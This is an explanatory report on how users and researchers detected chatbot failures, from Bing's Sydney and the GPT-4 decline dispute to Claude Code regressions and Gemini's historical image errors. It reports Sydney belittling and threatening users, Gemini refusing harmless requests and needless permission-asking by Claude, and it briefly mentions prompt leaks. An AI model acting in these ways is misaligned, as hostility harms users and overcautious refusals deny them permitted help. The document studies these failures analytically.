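Microsoft had tested the chatbot before releasing it. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes Brad Smith, the company's president, who wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together and built their own ways of measuring them. Scott's defence was that conversations like Roose's "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president who had presented the new Bing, told Axios that month that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) contrasts this attitude with keeping products in the lab until they are safe.

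Microsoft's staff could have found this behaviour before release, so Scott's word "impossible" is too strong. Roose needed no special access or equipment, only an evening of conversation that included questions about feelings. Scott gave a better explanation when he told Roose that most interactions in testing were shorter and more focused than Roose's. Testers had apparently used the product as a search engine and so had not asked about such things as its shadow self. In Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, a post of 21 February, the Bing team conceded that long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing".

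Such sessions were not especially rare either. Microsoft disclosed on 17 February that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if that count included the chatbot's replies, these conversations ran to about 25 questions, well past the point where problems reportedly began. A random sample of 300 real conversations would have contained about three of them. Not every long conversation turned hostile, and the figure comes from the preview, so Microsoft may not have known it beforehand. But in 2016 it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, from Twitter within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Matsakis argues that Microsoft's executives should have known how chatbots behave under provocation.

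During the same week, Microsoft's Bing team reported that feedback on answers was "mostly positive", with 71% thumbs up. GeekWire's reporter, who used Bing daily, said the figure matched his experience and warned against judging the product by edge cases.

The 71% approval rate is compatible with the hostile replies, because an average can show that a product is useful while giving almost no information about the worst things it does. If 1 conversation in 100 turned hostile and every user affected pressed thumbs down, the rate would fall by at most one percentage point, and nobody would notice a drop from 72% to 71%. The figure also concerned answers, such as a summary with its links, so a user could approve of a dozen of them before the conversation went wrong. Some people may have given the strange replies a thumbs up, since users were treating the chatbot as "social entertainment", according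 to the same post.

### The forum post of November 2022

A user in India reported the same behaviour on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before Bing Chat's launch and a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Posting as Deepa Gupta on Microsoft's support forum, the user complained about a rude chatbot called Sidney. According to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, the chatbot had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed. You are wasting your time and energy." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes a passage in which it described itself as "perfect and superior" and rejected any feedback.

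Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum did not understand the complaint and asked whether it concerned Bing. The thread seems to have had no further effect until 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping firm Nomic, found it and wrote about it on Mastodon. A day earlier, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, had tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

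Mollman could not verify that the replies in the post were authentic, but they closely resemble the ones users posted in February. Gupta could not have copied those, because nobody had published them yet. The post also predates the press coverage of Sydney, so that coverage cannot have been the original cause of the hostility, though it may have made it worse.

The forum report failed largely because most readers could not try the same questions. Microsoft was testing the chatbot quietly in a few markets, and the company's own representative appears not to have known the chatbot existed. In February many people had access at once and were posting their results under the chatbot's shared nickname, Sydney, which made the reports easy to find and compare. Reporters could then ask executives about them. Roose's column described only one conversation, but Microsoft limited the chatbot the day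 after the column appeared. As a columnist at a national newspaper, Roose had far more readers than a user on a support forum, and other testers' reports had already made his account easy to believe.

MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) reproduces a statement Microsoft gave The Verge about its earlier tests. In it, Microsoft's Roulston called Sydney "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models" that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020, and said that what it learned there had helped to shape the new Bing. The statement did not mention complaints, and it gave readers the impression that the Indian users had tried quite different technology.

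That impression was partly wrong. Roose (2024) reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the deployment safety board. The board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, was supposed to review new models. Microsoft first denied having used any OpenAI model in India. After publication, it confirmed "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4 (a flight is a trial on a limited group of users). It added that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. The dates fit, so Gupta may well have been talking to that model, but no one has shown it.

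Kokotajlo had also heard that the board learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. This account was second-hand, and Microsoft's confirmation did not clearly cover it. If it is true, some complaints reached people with the authority to act, who decided not to. Jacob Hilton, another OpenAI researcher at the time, told The New Yorker that the missing safety review was "kind of completely ignored", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. An independent member of OpenAI's board heard about the test only from an employee after a board meeting, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

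### The turn limits

On Friday 17 February Microsoft limited each session to five turns, a turn being one question and one reply, and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the old conversation from the model's input. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney, answering that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Microsoft then relaxed the limits in steps:

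| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| June | 30 | 300 |

Digital Trends gives the date of the March change, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports the last one.

If Microsoft's diagnosis was right, a five-turn limit should have prevented most of the problems, because a conversation could no longer gradually become hostile or romantic over an hour. Roose's session would have ended just after he asked to see the chatbot's rules, eleven messages before it wrote about wanting to be free. Microsoft could also introduce the limit quickly because it did not have to retrain the model.

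The cap on conversation length left the underlying fault in place, since the model would presumably still have gone wrong in a long conversation. It also could not prevent prompt leaks, which need only a message or two. The chatbot had revealed its code name to Roose in its third reply. Some of the hostility may have survived even in short sessions. When the limit was six turns, Microsoft announced that it had improved behaviours that made replies seem "defensive or adversarial". The same change dealt with replies that the chatbot had "unnecessarily constrained", so the company evidently thought that some of its restrictions had gone too far.

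The limits also took away longer chats, which many people used. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, but within days it acknowledged requests for longer chats, both for searching and for conversation. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. Someone comparing laptops or planning a trip could easily need more than five questions, and had to explain everything again after each reset.

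Other users missed Sydney itself and complained that Microsoft had "lobotomised" it. Some believed it had been sentient, but its appeal did not depend on that belief. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had called his encounter with Sydney "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life". The qualities that alarmed Roose, such as the emotional language and the readiness to argue, were much of what interested Sydney's admirers. Counting complaints would not have settled whether to keep these qualities, because users disagreed about whether to remove the persona or restore it.

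Microsoft's compromise was to let users choose between a "Precise" tone for short, search-like answers, a "Creative" tone for longer, chattier ones, and a "Balanced" tone in between. The limits on conversation length do not seem to have driven people away. Endicott reported in *Everything new for Bing* that Microsoft announced Bing had passed 100 million daily active users in the same week it raised the limit to ten turns. By June a session could run to 30 turns, twice the length at which the Bing team had found the problem in February, so the company must by then have been relying on something other than short conversations to keep the chatbot civil.

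## Users report that a chatbot has changed, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, Microsoft announced that it was limiting Bing Chat conversations to five turns. Since then, users have often complained about changes that no developer had announced, such as a chatbot becoming lazier, more forgetful or quicker to refuse. These complaints are hard to judge because a chatbot's answers vary even when nobody has altered it, and few people keep its old answers. In several cases, however, researchers later measured the change or the developer published an account of it. Users in those cases were mostly right that something had changed, but less reliable about what had changed and why.

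### The dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4, released a few months earlier, had got worse. Some believed that OpenAI had weakened it to save computing costs, which the company denied. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws. Either explanation would produce the same complaints, so collecting more of them could not show which was right.

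In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) measured differences between the March and June versions of the model. The researchers could put identical questions to both because OpenAI offered programmers dated copies, called snapshots, through its API. They set the randomness of the answers close to the minimum. In the test that attracted most attention, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) and told it to think step by step. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to a Scientific American article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Some users took this as proof of what they had suspected.

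In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described a flaw in the test. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would score zero, without either doing any mathematics. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They believed the model's default guess had changed without any change in its ability.

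Six numbers are enough to show the problem. The table scores three simple rules, none of which involves properly testing whether a number is prime:

| Number | Correct answer | Always "prime" | Always "composite" | "Composite" if even or ending in 5, otherwise "prime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10007 | prime | right | wrong | right |
| 17077 | prime | right | wrong | right |
| 19997 | prime | right | wrong | right |
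| 16450 | composite (even) | wrong | right | right |
| 9175 | composite (5 × 1835) | wrong | right | right |
| 4323 | composite (3 × 1441) | wrong | right | wrong |
| Score on the primes alone | | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Score on all six | | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The two rules score the same across all six numbers, but testing only the primes makes a switch from the first rule to the second look like a total collapse in accuracy.

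In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested 500 primes and 500 composites drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when it called almost every number composite. The objection therefore accounts for much of the original drop, but not all.

The third rule in the table may reconcile the two sets of results. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range are even or end in 5. A model that classified those as composite and everything else as prime would get about 84% right on the balanced test, which is what the March version scored. It would get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong, because they had removed every number with a factor below 30. The matching score does not prove that the March version worked that way, and Chen and colleagues found its reasoning mostly sound in eight answers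 that they read.

The June version had also stopped explaining its reasoning. Its average answer fell from 638 characters to about four, usually just "[No]". In March, asking for step-by-step reasoning had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made almost no difference. Users who relied on that instruction had a legitimate complaint, even if a different prompt could still have brought out the old ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list this sensitivity to prompts among the hard problems in testing language models.

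The study gives much less support to the broader claim that GPT-4 was in decline. The June version did better on questions that required combining several facts. It did worse on a coding test partly because it added text around its programs and the researchers counted only answers that ran exactly as written. GPT-3.5, the older model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime-number test. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou as saying it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was getting better or worse. The researchers also tested the API, not the ChatGPT app, where many of the complaints came from, and they did not suggest that OpenAI had weakened the model on purpose.

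### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Someone reported it on Reddit on 26 November, according to an Ars Technica article kept by the AI Incident Database, and many more people tried it over the following weekend. In *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, a 404 Media reporter got the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Others found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza also caused it.

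This fault was unusually easy to confirm because the chatbot failed in the same way for everyone. Users did not need statistics or a record of earlier answers. They could also work out which part of the system was responsible. Willison noted in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the names caused no trouble in the API, which pointed to a filter in the consumer app rather than the model.

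OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake. It later described the tool as one of its internal privacy tools and said ChatGPT sometimes withheld information about people to protect their privacy, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters. OpenAI restored the name, but several others still caused the error, The Independent reported in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

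Users had less success explaining the fault. Some on Reddit suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but no evidence supported this. Several people on the list had complained that ChatGPT made false statements about them, which was a better clue. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened a defamation case in 2023. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, said in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* that OpenAI had created the filter in April 2023 after dealing with Hood's complaint. Techdirt's writer considered such explanations speculation. If Edwards is right, at least part of the filter had existed for about 19 months when the public noticed it.

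### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse and less consistent. Nobody had retrained the models, and Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run them.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models and main dates |
|---|---|---|
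| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained syntax errors | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, 25 August to 4 September; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

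The third and most obscure fault came from an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability, and the software picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find these, and on one type of chip the compiler error could make this method miss the most likely one. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it happened to hide this error too. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The error then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

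Anthropic gave the share of affected requests only for the misrouting. At first, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 were misrouted. The share rose after 29 August, when the company made a routine change to how it spread traffic among its servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

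Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server as the first, so one person could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague got none, and both of their reports would be accurate. Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services were even less likely to see the problem. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

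Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because they were not sensitive enough. Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. Average scores also barely changed, because few requests were affected. Suppose misrouting cut the rate of correct answers from 80% to 60% on the 0.8% of requests it affected. Accuracy across all traffic would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and an evaluation on a correctly configured server would show no fall. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public.

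User reports were more sensitive but harder to interpret. The three faults caused different symptoms on different models at different times, which together looked like random deterioration. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the failed conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. The reports still proved useful, and Anthropic thanked users in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for "detailed community reports that helped us identify and isolate these bugs".

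Many users had suspected Anthropic of running a weaker model to save money when demand was high. The company denied ever doing so, and the faults it described are enough to explain the complaints.

### Claude Code and its users' logs, spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code began to build in March 2026, and this time some users had measured how the tool had changed. Claude Code reads, edits and runs a programmer's files, and records each session on the user's computer. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, appears to have posted the most widely shared analysis, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). It covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 actions by the tool. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that Claude had gone from reading code an average of 6.6 times before each edit to reading it twice. An automatic check for stopping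 early, dodging responsibility or asking needless permission had never been triggered before 8 March, but was then triggered about ten times a day until the end of the month.

The analysis also linked these changes to a fall in how much reasoning Claude wrote before acting. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed this part on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning from users, so stored sessions no longer contained it, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that Claude was reasoning less. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't affect the count of files read, which the logs recorded directly. Cherny did confirm that the model had set the length of its own reasoning since 9 February, and that the default effort level had been medium since early March.

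Anthropic published its own findings on 23 April, seven weeks after the change in default effort. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three causes:

| Change | In force, 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers with less reasoning |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
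| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The bug came from an attempt to save users money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but it cleared it at every later turn as well. Claude therefore kept working on a task while losing its record of why it had started. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff. The bug occurred only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

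The system prompt instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless a task needed more. Staff tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. They found the 3% drop only after the complaints, when they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time.

Laurenzo's dates fit the first cause best. The behaviour she described had changed by early March, before the bug or the new instruction existed. The decision to let the model choose how long to think may also have contributed, although Anthropic did not list it among the three causes. In another comment, bcherny reported reading five sessions that a user had identified by their feedback numbers. All were set to high effort, but Claude had written no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a software version.

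Users were therefore right about the decline, and Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, acknowledged that their complaints were "grounded in real problems". They were only partly right about the motive. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default effort, partly because Claude was using too many tokens, the units of text that determine computing cost. But it had announced the change in a pop-up message, and there is no public evidence that it was secretly rationing computing power. Some users were still angry about Anthropic's earlier replies, and Fortune (2026) reported that they felt "gaslit". Anthropic said it was ultimately able to find the faults because of people who had submitted feedback from inside the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples.

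### Filters, swearing and a reader poll, August to November 2026

Other complaints from 2026 rest on much weaker evidence. In late August, users of Google's Gemini app reported that it had begun to refuse harmless requests, including fiction that mentioned blood and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The fullest account, *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), comes from The AI Downside, an anonymous site that relies mostly on forum posts. It dates the change to an app update of about 26 August, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". According to figures it cites from the app-tracking company MWM, the app's rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

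A falling rating shows that people were unhappy, but not that filters were the reason or that the update had changed the filters. Google can alter a filter on its servers without updating the app, so the link to a particular app version may be a coincidence. The question about Markdown would be a better test, because anyone could repeat it and count the refusals. But without results from before the update, a high count would show that the filter was too strict without showing whether it had recently become stricter.

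Changes in tone are even harder to establish. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* (20 August), Graham Barlow described ChatGPT swearing in a chat about a television series. His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he found two Reddit threads about it. Several independent reports make a real change more likely, and users had been right about the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. But Barlow had already written "God damn" in that conversation, so the chatbot may have been matching his style. A fair comparison would use new conversations with the same opening, on accounts with no saved memories or personality settings.

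In October, the technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether Gemini had got worse. More than 1,200 voted, with over 60% saying yes and just under 20% saying no, according to *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026). People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a poll. The article that invited responses, *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), was not neutral either, and called Gemini "horrendous" as a voice assistant.

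Many of these readers may nevertheless have been getting worse answers, because on 9 October, five days before the article appeared, Google had restricted which models some customers could use. *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026) reports that subscribers to the cheapest paid plan lost the Pro models and people on the free plan lost the newer ones, while the more expensive plans stayed the same. A user who lost access could get a weaker model in the same app and conclude that Gemini had got worse, although no individual model had changed. The restriction can't explain complaints from subscribers to the more expensive plans, and the published totals don't separate them from the customers who lost models.

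### Telling a real change from a false alarm

Chance alone regularly produces false reports that a chatbot has become worse. Suppose an unchanged chatbot answers a certain question correctly 90% of the time, and a million people each ask that question on two different days. About 9% of them, or 90,000 people, will get a right answer followed by a wrong one. Another 90,000 will see the reverse, but they have less reason to post about it. If one in a hundred of the disappointed users complains on a forum, it will receive 900 sincere but mistaken reports of a decline.

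Repeating the question helps to rule out chance. If the old success rate was 90%, an unchanged chatbot would give 14 or fewer correct answers in 20 attempts only about 1% of the time. A score that low is good evidence of a change, provided that the tester chose the question in advance and not because the chatbot had just failed it. The wording also has to stay the same, since GPT-4's score on prime numbers in March 2023 depended heavily on whether the prompt asked for reasoning. A set of questions should have a mixture of correct answers, so that testers don't mistake a change in the chatbot's default guess for a change in its ability.

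Testers also need a dated baseline, which they usually have to save before they suspect a change. Chen and colleagues could go back to the March model because OpenAI had kept a snapshot for programmers, but people using a consumer app normally can't return to an old version. Laurenzo's analysis was persuasive because the logs already covered months of similar work. But the logs came from one working environment, and a change in the work could have affected the counts.

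A comparison has to identify the version tested, including the model, the subscription plan, the app and its settings. The API was unaffected in both the blocked-names case and the Claude Code case. A researcher who tested Claude only through the API in April 2026 would have found nothing wrong, even though the decline that Claude Code's users reported was real.

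## Gemini's images of historical people, February 2024

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app asked for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers and founders of the United States, and many of the people in the results were not white. Users could spot these errors from a single picture, without a record of earlier answers, because the history was well known. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people three weeks after launching the feature. Commentators still disagree about whether the cause was politics, a clumsy correction of an older bias or poor testing.

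### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot at the start of February, a few days before renaming the chatbot Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). A separate model, Imagen 2, generated the images. Users noticed problems soon after launch, but the complaints did not spread widely until the third week. Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post on X by an account called EndofWokeness. It showed Gemini's response to a request for a Founding Father of America: a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin, all in colonial dress. Elon Musk, who owns X, helped spread the post.

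Another user asked Gemini for an image of a German soldier in 1943. Gemini refused, but when he misspelled "soldier" it produced images of several people of colour in German uniforms, according to *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Bangkok Post. Other users got similar images of Vikings and popes.

On Wednesday 21 February, Google said it was "generally a good thing" that Gemini showed a wide range of people, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Google paused images of people the next morning and published an explanation on Friday. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also promised staff better launch processes and more red teaming. Within months, however, Google's AI-written search summaries, called AI Overviews, were making widely shared errors.

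Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said on 26 February that the function would return in a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Google began to restore it six months later, in August, with a new model, Imagen 3, for paying customers writing in English. Google's *New in Gemini* ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Android Authority's *I tested Google’s fancy image generator and quickly found its limits* (2024) found that people with free accounts still could not make images of people in early November. They got the function later, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

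### The two faults Google named

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, attributed the failures to two faults. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also wrote that the model had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

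The first fault explains the images of the Founding Fathers, but the second does not fully explain the refusals. Gemini produced glamour shots of Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but refused to produce one of a white couple, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Its refusal message was that it could not make images based on specific ethnicities and skin tones. A model that was only too cautious about ethnicity should have refused all of these requests.

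The users had changed only one word of the prompt, so their result is stronger evidence than a single odd picture. Some part of the system must have treated "white" differently from "Chinese". Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, but he did not say why it had refused this one. He also did not explain what he meant by "over time". The feature was three weeks old, so he may have meant changes during development or an adjustment after launch.

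### How a prompt can change on its way to the image model

Google's word "tuned" could refer to several methods. One is to train the image model further until vague prompts produce more varied people. Another is to have a language model in the chatbot rewrite the user's message as a description for the image model. The developer can instruct the language model to add an ethnicity or gender where the user gave none, so a request for a car mechanic might become one for an Asian mechanic and another for a Black woman holding a wrench. The image model then draws from the new description, which the user doesn't see.

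Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* quotes OpenAI's 2022 announcement of a similar technique for its image model DALL-E. OpenAI applied it to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". "Viking" doesn't specify a race either, but it implies one, so such a rule needs a further step that uses knowledge of history to tell the two cases apart.

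There is some evidence that Gemini rewrote prompts in this way. About two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI expert, published a method for getting Gemini to leak its prompts, according to Maginative. He observed that Google explicitly added different ethnicities to users' prompts. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* reports getting historically accurate pictures from ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2. This suggests that the fault lay in the software between the user and Imagen 2, although ImageFX may have had its own settings.

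*Google's Culture of Fear*, an openly hostile article by Solana in the online publication Pirate Wires, gives the most detailed account. The unnamed insiders he quotes say that a small language model rewrote the prompts. Google had trained this model, they say, on examples that another model produced from several pages of diversity instructions. If they are right, "tuning" and "rewriting" describe the same thing, because Google had tuned the model that did the rewriting.

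In its explanation, Google confirmed that the feature used Imagen 2, was tuned to show a range of people and had become too cautious. It did not confirm any text of hidden instructions or the chain of models that Solana describes. Those details rest on the leak, the comparison with ImageFX and the anonymous insiders.

### Why generic test prompts would have missed the fault

Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, distinguished between two kinds of prompt in a statement quoted by Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*. For open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, Google would continue to reflect its global user base. Historical prompts, he wrote, had "more nuance to them". Raghavan added prompts that name a group. The three kinds call for different results:

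| Kind of prompt | Example | Desired result | Gemini's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Someone walking a dog | A range of people | A range of people, according to Google |
| Specified group | A white couple | A white couple | A refusal, though Chinese and Black couples worked |
| Historical | A Founding Father of America | A white man in colonial dress | Men of several other ethnicities in colonial dress |
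| Historical | A German soldier in 1943 | A soldier who fits the period | A refusal, then people of colour after a misspelling |

Google did not say which prompts it had tested. If 950 out of 1,000 had been generic, Gemini could have failed all of the other 50 and still scored 95%.

Even with plenty of historical prompts in the test set, the scoring method could hide the fault. If staff had scored each set of pictures by the number of ethnic groups it contained, Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers would have scored very well. To catch the error, somebody had to write down the right answer for each prompt in advance.

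Different users repeatedly got this failure with short, ordinary requests, so a dozen historical prompts would probably have revealed it, whereas some rare failures take hundreds of thousands of tests to find. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted by Ben Thompson in Stratechery, called requests for Vikings or ice hockey players "the base case, not an edge case".

### An experiment on diversity and historical accuracy

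In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy image models lose when their prompts ask for diversity. They could not test Gemini because of the pause, so they used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion 2.0.

The researchers had GPT-4o propose historical events and the kinds of people who took part in them. GPT-4o then used Wikipedia passages to label which racial groups or genders were present and which was the most common. The final set had 756 items, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

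For each item, the researchers asked for an image of representative people, first with a plain prompt and then with a diversity phrase added. One phrase asked for people from diverse groups, and the other said anyone could have the role regardless of skin colour or race. A program then sorted the faces into seven racial groups, and the researchers compared the groups in each picture with those in the label.

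Suppose everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white people and three other groups. The model is right about white people and about the three groups that are absent from both the event and the picture, so it scores four out of seven, or 57%. It also has a surplus of three groups. The results for DALL-E 3 on race were as follows, with the surplus converted from a percentage of the seven groups:

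| Prompt | Accuracy on which groups were present | Average surplus of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Asks for diverse groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Asks for diverse groups, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Says anyone could have the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| Says anyone could have the role, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both phrases therefore lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy by more than eight percentage points and Stable Diffusion's by between three and five. Even the plain prompts produced many errors, so removing the diversity instruction would not have made the pictures accurate.

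DALL-E 3's accuracy on the most numerous group fell from 77.4% to about 72%. This drop could reflect a larger change in the pictures, because the score covers all seven groups and a picture with the wrong leading group loses only two points out of seven. If about 18% of the pictures switched from the right leading group to a wrong one, the score would fall by five percentage points.

The results on gender are less reliable. For one of the phrases, the two models' published figures are identical to two decimal places on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The paper's main averages, an 11% fall in accuracy and a 182% rise in surplus diversity, include those figures.

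The proposed remedy is to have a language model describe who took part in the event, drawing on its training or on Wikipedia, and add this description to the image prompt. Telling the language model to think step by step was not enough, because its response could correctly state that only men had been involved and then propose changing that anyway. DALL-E 3 was more accurate with the facts from Wikipedia than with the plain prompt. However, the test favoured the Wikipedia version because the researchers had used the same search method to label the correct answers. A chatbot would also need to identify which requests are historical, which the researchers had done in advance for the experiment.

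### What researchers have measured on newer models

By 2025 most image models were making the opposite mistake, showing too little variety when a prompt left race and gender open. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 60 prompts, with 100 images generated for each. Twenty prompts left race and gender open, 20 implied a gender, such as "pope", and 20 implied a race, such as "samurai". Nearly all the models, including Google's Imagen 3, showed too little variety on the open prompts but rarely added people who did not fit the others. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety and also made the most inappropriate additions. The best results came from having a language model decide which attributes each prompt left open and then rewrite the prompt accordingly.

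Historical errors also occur without any diversity instruction. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images of everyday activities in past periods with three open models. Some showed headphones in the 18th century, a laptop in the 1930s or a smartphone in the 1950s. The mix of races and genders was also often implausible when compared with a language model's estimates, which the study used instead of historical records.

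Google's newer models have tended strongly to draw white people. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four generic descriptions, including "a person" and "someone", 400 times each. Software classified more than 96% of the 3,200 pictures as showing white people. Balestri used APIs, so the result may not hold in the Gemini app, but in this test the newer Gemini model failed at the kind of generic request that Gemini had handled as Google wanted in 2024.

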